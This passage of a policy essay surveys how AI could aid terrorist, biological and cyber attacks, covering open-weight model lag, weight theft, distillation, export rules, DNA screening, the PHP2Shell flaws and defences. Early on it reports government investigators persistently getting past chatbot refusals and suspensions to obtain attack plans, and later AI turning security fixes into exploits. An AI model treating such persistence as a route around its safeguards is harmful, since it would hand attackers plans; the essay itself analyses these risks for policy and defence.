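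The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested persistence instead. For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), published in November, its investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in the spring. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

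Every platform's safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time. Claude had ranked among the safest models in the other test, so refusing a single question is apparently weak evidence that a model will resist someone who keeps trying for hours.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. They succeeded on all four, which shows that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail or which company's are best. The test had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it does not measure uplift. It also took place before Fable's classifiers existed, and all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

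An investigator who triggers refusals and suspensions for hours leaves a long record. In a real case, that record might matter more than the refusals if someone at the company noticed it and called the police in time. GAO's results would be much more useful with a second test that measured how often companies notice such activity and report it in time.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

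Someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Estimates of that wait vary with when and how researchers measure it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2024 the research institute Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Most later estimates are shorter.

| Estimate | Lag | What it covers |
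|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 5 to 22 months | Range across different tasks |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 6 to 12 months | General ability |
| AISI, late 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Cyberattack |
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general tests |

The estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk as neatly as the table suggests. A model can also be close to the frontier in one subject and far behind in another. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular tests but trailed them badly in mathematics and cyberattack. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, cautioned that its overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from a single test with 41 tasks.

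A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a much smaller difference in ability, because the leading models are also improving faster. AISI first estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and later every 4.7 months. At the earlier rate, a model 12 months behind has about 35 per cent of the leader's ability (0.5^(12/8)). At the later rate, a model five months behind has about 48 per cent (0.5^(5/4.7)), so the leader is still about twice as capable even though the lag in this example has fallen by more than half.

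For someone defending a hospital's network, though, the number of months matters more than the ratio, because it is roughly how long they have between learning what the best closed model can do and facing criminals who can do the same with a downloaded model.

### Decisions that cannot be reversed

A company that runs a closed service can add a classifier after an unexpected problem appears, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate such problems before release, because it cannot recall the model and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

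A licence does little to prevent misuse of open weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Kimi K3's licence as restrictive. A large business with lawyers will probably respect it, but a gang already breaking the law has no reason to. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

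Testing a model before publication is essential, but the results can be hard to act on. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical work in biology. Other open-weight models scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss could make new biological capabilities available, and released the model.

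Developers can reasonably consider how much danger a release adds, because withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is already public. But small additions accumulate when every developer compares its model with the last one released. If each release were 5 per cent more dangerous than the one before, twenty releases would multiply the danger by about 2.7 (1.05^20), even though nobody had decided to accept an increase that large.

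### Taking the hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot went further than a licence with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It tried to prevent the model from learning some of a dangerous ability at all, whereas a model that refuses requests still has the ability.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to attack software rising steadily during the later stages of training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

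The company compared versions trained with and without the material on an internal test of turning recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. With three attempts at each task, the version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the version trained without it solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

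Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker can partly make up for this by trying again. If every attempt were independent and every task equally hard, the filtered model would solve about 94 per cent of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than that. Even so, the model that Moonshot published on 4 November is far better at attacking software than the one it replaced.

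The modest effect is unsurprising, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Filtering should work better for subjects most users never need, such as the details of dangerous viruses, than for a skill so close to ordinary programming.

Moonshot said that open-weight models should not push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not claim to have made the model harmless, and argued that defenders need such abilities too, for example to check old software that nobody has reviewed. Maier notes that outsiders cannot verify the comparison with closed models because it rests on an internal test. Moonshot's rule also defines safety relative to competitors' models, so if American companies release a much more dangerous closed model, the rule would allow Moonshot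 to publish an equally dangerous open-weight one a few months later.

Still, few developers have published a comparison like this, and others could easily do so. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to growing fear of autonomous hacking, so public pressure may have had some effect.

### Should companies publish their most capable models?

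People who defend open-weight models usually argue first that scientists outside the big companies, including safety researchers, need the weights to study what happens inside a model. Open-weight models also let a hospital or law firm use AI without sending confidential records to another company. That matters more now that Anthropic keeps every conversation with its most capable models for 30 days.

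The sovereignty argument for open-weight models was rather abstract until June 2026, when a decision in Washington cut off customers all over the world from Fable overnight. A government or business that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could not have lost access to it that way. People who worry about concentrated power add that a handful of companies should not decide who may use the best tools, as they do under vetted access.

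The economic case is plausible but harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. They also point to rapid growth in AI projects from Asia, Africa and Latin America, but acknowledge that little research exists on advanced open-weight models. Most of the benefit could well come from ordinary models that nobody wants to restrict.

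The main argument for holding some models back is that a developer can later publish a model it wrongly withheld, but cannot take back one it wrongly published. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a developer will always have some doubt about whether a model it publishes is safe, and that doubt will grow with the model's abilities.

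Defenders of openness reply that the more people examine a model, the more of its problems they find and fix. That has often worked for ordinary software, where the developer can send everyone a corrected version. It works less well for open-weight models, because a criminal can keep using the old version. But people can also use open-weight models to find flaws in other software, which most benefits small organisations that cannot get vetted access.

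Few serious proposals would ban open-weight models altogether. Özcan and colleagues want tiers of access, with full publication only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Tech Against Terrorism also opposes a ban and would rather act on testing and distribution, which could include asking websites not to host models stripped of their safeguards. A determined person could still find a copy, but it would be less convenient.

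Delaying the release of the few models with unusually dangerous abilities seems a reasonable compromise. Most researchers would lose little, since they could use the previous generation in the meantime, and defenders would get a head start. An indefinite delay would make the concern about concentrated power much stronger. The compromise also fails if a single capable developer refuses to join. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can already publish what another considers too dangerous.

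### Stealing the weights

Keeping weights private works only if nobody steals them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) ranks attackers on a five-step scale and sets out a security level to stop each kind.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
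| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Level 3 matters most for defending against non-state actors. It calls for measures such as keeping the weights in a few closely controlled places, limiting how many employees can access them, and paying outsiders to try to break in. In 2024, RAND thought that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would require help from governments.

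A large model's size gives defenders an unusual advantage. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take about three hours to copy at a billion bits per second. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to ten million bits per second, the same theft would take 13 days:

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 1.12 million seconds ≈ 13 days

If stealing a model takes a two-week transfer, security staff have much more time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on the rate of outgoing data in 2025. These limits must leave room for the model's ordinary answers, and they do not help against an employee who can walk out with a drive.

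Sharing weights with a vetted group is much riskier than giving the same group access to a service. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had no way to revoke access to those copies, whereas Anthropic can close the account of anyone on its approved list who misuses Mythos.

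AI may also be making RAND's scale outdated. The scale describes attackers by their people, time and money, but an AI agent can reduce the need for all three. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed a median of $168 to break into AISI's simulated Zero Energy network. AI companies should be far better defended than that simulated firm, but an attacker with a level 2 budget may soon be able to mount what used to be a level 3 attack.

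If a government stole a valuable model, criminals would not immediately gain access to it, because the government would have good reason to keep it to itself. But the theft would create a second copy that the developer could not protect, and the government's security might be worse than the developer's.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's answers so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. A company can do this without access to the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

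On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique.

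Both positions can be true, since using a standard technique can still breach a contract. How much the Chinese companies gained matters more for the spread of dangerous abilities. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

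Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, more specifically accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on Fable's best answers. The Decoder suggests that such training could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than in other subjects. Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking questions, so a company copying its answers would have collected few about hacking.

Fable alone probably doesn't account for much of Kimi K3's ability, because the public had been able to use it for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Fable was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and the announcement came in the middle of that month. That is very little time to build most of a frontier model's abilities, although a developer can add new data late in training, and Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models.

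If The Decoder is right, classifiers meant to stop individual hackers also kept some abilities out of rival models. But the benefit did not last long, as about three months later K3.1 Pro did far better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hacking test, even with the security material removed. Evidently, a company with a strong base model and enough compute can develop such abilities itself.

Anthropic's classifiers also screen for distillation and send suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Distillation is hard to detect because a question asked to collect training data can look exactly like a customer's ordinary question. Opus 4.8 is also capable, so its answers are still worth copying. Stricter identity checks would make large-scale collection harder, but would also put off honest customers.

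A terrorist group is unlikely to distil a frontier model, because it would need a good model to start from and the chips to train it. Distillation matters to small groups mainly when a company does it and then publishes the resulting model. Anthropic is concerned that such a model could have nearly the abilities of the original without its safeguards.

### Who decides what gets released?

Companies mostly decide for themselves. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. It also ordered a classified process for measuring the models' cyber abilities and deciding which are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Anthropic has promised the government early access to such models and their safeguards so officials can test both.

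Ten days after signing an order for voluntary reviews, the government used export controls to force Fable offline. American companies therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with the reviews. But the order focuses on cyberattacks. Tech Against Terrorism complains that government reviews in general also cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks but treat terrorism as secondary. The bomb plots in GAO's test could therefore fall outside them.

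The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and therefore encourages developers to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

None of this gives Western governments much influence over Moonshot, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's rules could matter more. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

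The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal has not yet stopped frontier releases.

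A licensing system would still let Beijing block a Chinese model before its release, which no Western government can do. Beijing has its own reasons to fear a model that helps criminals attack Chinese banks. But it also gains influence when other countries build on Chinese models, and the simplified licences suggest that it cares more about this influence for now.

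## What protects people once a dangerous capability has spread?

Once criminals or terrorists can download a capable model, a chatbot's refusals no longer stop them. The remaining protections work whichever model an attacker uses, such as up-to-date software, a DNA supplier that turns down a suspicious order, or a hospital with its own generator. A few months' warning is enough to improve many defences against cyberattack, but some of the most important defences against disease take years to build, so work on them has to start long before anyone is sure of the danger.

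### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands forever. Because the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling, a rule against every model that could help a novice attack the power grid would eventually have to cover laptops. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives this some support with its 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

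Toner calls the delay between a capability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones an "adaptation buffer", and favors using it to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Keeping new models private for a while lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting does too, because defenders can start preparing before the first model with the capability exists.

She admits that the buffer could fail. Several threats might arrive at once, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving defenders with no warning.

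*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways defenders can reduce harm. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more likely to be punished, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when one does. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's examples include international agreements to prosecute attackers (avoidance), AI tools that find and repair weaknesses (defence), and backup power for hospitals (remedy). The paper compares restricting AI models to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to preparing for the climate change that happens anyway.

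Kempkey and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity. Avoidance lowers the attempt rate, defence lowers the success rate and remedy lowers the severity, so halving all three would cut expected harm to an eighth. This calculation doesn't hold if one event defeats several measures together, such as a power cut that also stops engineers from talking to each other about repairs.

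### Is a few months long enough?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattack capability, and described that gap as time to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI that October, reached a similar figure.

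Release dates are only a rough guide to how long defenders have to prepare. Developers and government testers often get a head start because they see a model before the public does. But a hospital cannot prepare until somebody tells it what to expect and pays for the work, and criminals who buy illegally resold access to closed models don't have to wait for an open one. The gap between closed and open models also changes. On general tests, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, so a defender who plans around an average gap could be unprepared for a particular release.

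In biology, the delay before open-weight models match closed ones looks far too short to prepare defences. A RAND report of August 2026 proposes nine overlapping defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and the hardest of them take more than four years to build, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). If open-weight models were six months behind, a capability that appeared in a closed model on the day work began would have been public for at least three and a half years by the time those defences were ready.

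Early forecasts are therefore much more valuable in biology. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices create known pathogens had already begun by 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. When Active Site tested models from the middle of that year in a laboratory, novices who had them were no more likely to finish the work than those who didn't. The warning may have come early, but only an early warning is useful for a defence that takes four years.

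### Barriers to a biological attack

An AI model can help design a genetic sequence, but someone has to turn the sequence into physical DNA before it can do anything. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA.

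Screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. This is an advantage because AI tools for biology are already widespread. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Of the advanced tools that reviewers classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. RAND's analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training. They expect it to do much less against a state programme or a well-funded group, which governments have to deter instead.

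The law on screening orders for synthetic DNA differs between countries and has changed several times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to rules under which scientists with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and called for replacement screening rules that May. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal has no legal force unless the EU adopts it. In September 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) still described the oversight of high-risk research as a patchwork of laws and agencies. Where screening is voluntary, suppliers that screen bear a cost that their competitors can avoid.

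If an attack gets through, the next defence is to notice the outbreak early. Doctors report unusual cases, and public health agencies can test sewage for pathogens. If infections doubled every week, finding the outbreak four weeks sooner would mean facing one-sixteenth as many. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require governments to maintain disease surveillance and report possible international emergencies, but don't guarantee funding for it. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI biosecurity laboratory, which could help detect threats earlier, according to *The UK announces a new AI biosecurity lab* (Lloyd, 2026).

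People can wear masks before anyone has identified the disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, measures that prevent more than 60 per cent of those infections shrink the outbreak (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). Workplace safety law in many countries requires employers to protect staff from known hazards, but a mask stockpile for the general public usually depends on a government deciding to pay for one.

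Vaccines can protect people for longer, but they arrive later. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine about eleven months later. To shorten that wait, Toner suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine and facilities that can scale up production quickly, though she stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert.

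RAND's nine defences concentrate on preventing a release, because the report considers only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Preventing such an event is better than coping with it, but masks, surveillance and vaccine factories also help against natural pandemics, so money spent on them isn't wasted if nobody ever attacks.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers had to fix two critical flaws before attackers could exploit them widely.

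Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, traces the emergency to 2024, when researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP. Nobody knew how to exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, showed that an attacker could exploit them. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, but word leaked early. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes were ready, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

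The PHP team released the fixes on 21 October, but everyone who ran a server still had to install them. Governments urged them to do so immediately, and companies such as Cisco and Red Hat published advisories (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Some operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

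Attackers may have made a great many attempts but very few break-ins, which would explain why reports of the attacks seem to conflict. Arghire's (2026) *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* reported "mass activity" soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* said that large-scale attacks had not materialised. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. At the end of the month Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

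Irei asks whether the industry overreacted. People can ask this after any successful emergency response, because the disaster it was meant to prevent doesn't happen. The best evidence comes from the servers that nobody updated. Arghire noted that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, so an easy attack should have led to many break-ins. None had been reported after five days, which suggests that attacking at scale was harder than people feared, although a careful intruder can go unnoticed for months.

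AI helped the defenders here, because researchers found the danger before criminals were using it widely. But the case also shows how AI can turn a seemingly harmless bug into a serious one. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years. Most large software projects have old bugs that someone chose not to fix, and those decisions now need another look. In late November, after PHP's repair, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw.

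### Can defenders repair software fast enough?

Attackers can also use a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, access to fixes for the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions they tried, at about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

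The $1,000 figure excludes the earlier research, which brought the total above $100,000. Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. Mozilla has also fixed a separate flaw that the attacks on the newest versions depended on. Still, a criminal who copied the approach would not have to pay for all that research again.

Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may not be fast enough. If fixes became public at random moments in a weekly cycle, an attacker who needed two days to turn a fix into an attack would finish before the next update about 71 per cent of the time (5 ÷ 7), and one who needed 12 hours would do so about 93 per cent of the time (6.5 ÷ 7). With daily updates, the slower attacker would always be too late and the faster one would beat the update half the time. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are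 ready to ship, which would remove the attacker's head start.

Defenders can get ahead by using the best models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected organisations early access so they can find and repair flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. Mozilla also runs frontier models on its own code. But the number of flaws repaired doesn't show how many remain, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that counts of published flaws are not a reliable measure of security.

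Repairing most of a program's flaws may not be enough. If a program had 50 flaws that an attacker could find, and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of repairing each one first, they would have about an 8 per cent chance of repairing all 50 (0.95^50). Good software therefore has several layers of protection, so that an attacker who exploits one flaw still has other layers to get past.

### Software that comes with a proof

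In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing in a particular way, and a computer checks every step. This avoids having to search for individual flaws, but it used to be far too slow for ordinary software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude had to repair bugs first. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library used with RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

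That guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, and a proof about a library can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Within those limits, though, even a more capable attacker can't exploit the flaw, because it doesn't exist. An ordinary repair fixes one flaw but doesn't rule out others.

This is the best reason to think that AI could eventually favour defenders in software. But that shift could take a long time, because 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's code and people are using AI to write more every day. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall, which seems wise given the current evidence.

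### Why people are harder to protect than software

| What has to happen | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Firefox or Chrome ships its next update | Up to a week |
| Open-weight models catch up in cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Scientists develop a vaccine, as for COVID-19 | 11 months |
| Governments build the hardest of RAND's defences | More than 4 years |

In software, the ease of copying that makes AI hard to contain also helps defenders, because a company can write one fix and send it to every user at almost no cost. A vaccine, by contrast, must be tested in trials and then manufactured, and each dose protects mainly the person who agrees to take it. AI may shorten the design stage, but a person's immune system would still need weeks to respond.

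Cybersecurity defenders also get constant practice, because criminals attack every day and each failure shows what to fix. A major biological attack might come without any smaller ones to learn from.

Hospitals run on software, but they can't simply switch off a ward's equipment to update it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The article also gives an example of an open model helping defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself. But Hugging Face is a technology company with many AI specialists, and few hospitals could do the same at short notice.

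### Who pays, and who goes without?

A small team maintains the programming language that most websites depend on, and no single website owner has much reason to pay for a thorough security audit of it. If an audit cost $1 million and saved each of 100,000 owners $50, the total savings would be five times the cost, but an owner who paid for it alone would save only $50. Protective equipment and disease surveillance have the same funding problem on a larger scale.

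Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to share the cost. They also warn that money and agreement may not be enough if institutions lack the staff and technical skill to act. With smoking, decades passed between wide recognition of the harm and effective measures against it. There is a good case that AI developers should help pay, since everyone else has limited time to prepare once they release a model. At present, developers mostly contribute by giving defenders early access to models, and they choose who gets it.

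A small business with an old server and no security staff is unlikely to be chosen for access to a frontier model. The NCSC found that standard security practice would have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, but the businesses most at risk are those that cannot manage standard practice. Automatic updates probably help them more than that access would, because updates require no expertise.

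Poorer countries are in a similar position in biology. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. RAND's analysts add that several of the defences they describe weaken if the United States acts alone. An outbreak that starts where nobody is testing for it can reach other countries before they notice, so rich countries would protect themselves by paying for laboratories abroad.

### What would more surveillance cost?

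Bostrom thought that a general defence against easy mass destruction would require watching the whole world. Toner shows how a policy with much more modest aims could gradually move towards the same kind of surveillance. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Controls on AI would expand in the same way.

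The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that enforcing nuclear controls sometimes required military confrontation, even though the material being tracked was scarce. Searching private computers for downloaded models would intrude on everyone and still miss people who hid their copies well.

Other defences need much less information about individuals. A sewage test covers a whole district without identifying anyone. DNA screening affects only people who order DNA. Masks and verified software require no surveillance, which is a good reason to spend money on them first.

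Some monitoring of AI use is harder to avoid. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research that enhances dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic linked the cases to state actors who routinely evade its access controls, and concluded that companies need to verify users and keep some user data. Virologists doing legitimate research would also have to accept both measures.

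RAND's analysts propose pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, since each may see only a part of a plot that looks harmless on its own. The pooled data could also become a detailed record of what scientists ask, read and buy, which a future government might use for other purposes. Deleting records after a few months and requiring a warrant to attach a name to them would reduce that danger, but would also make it easier to miss a plot that took years.
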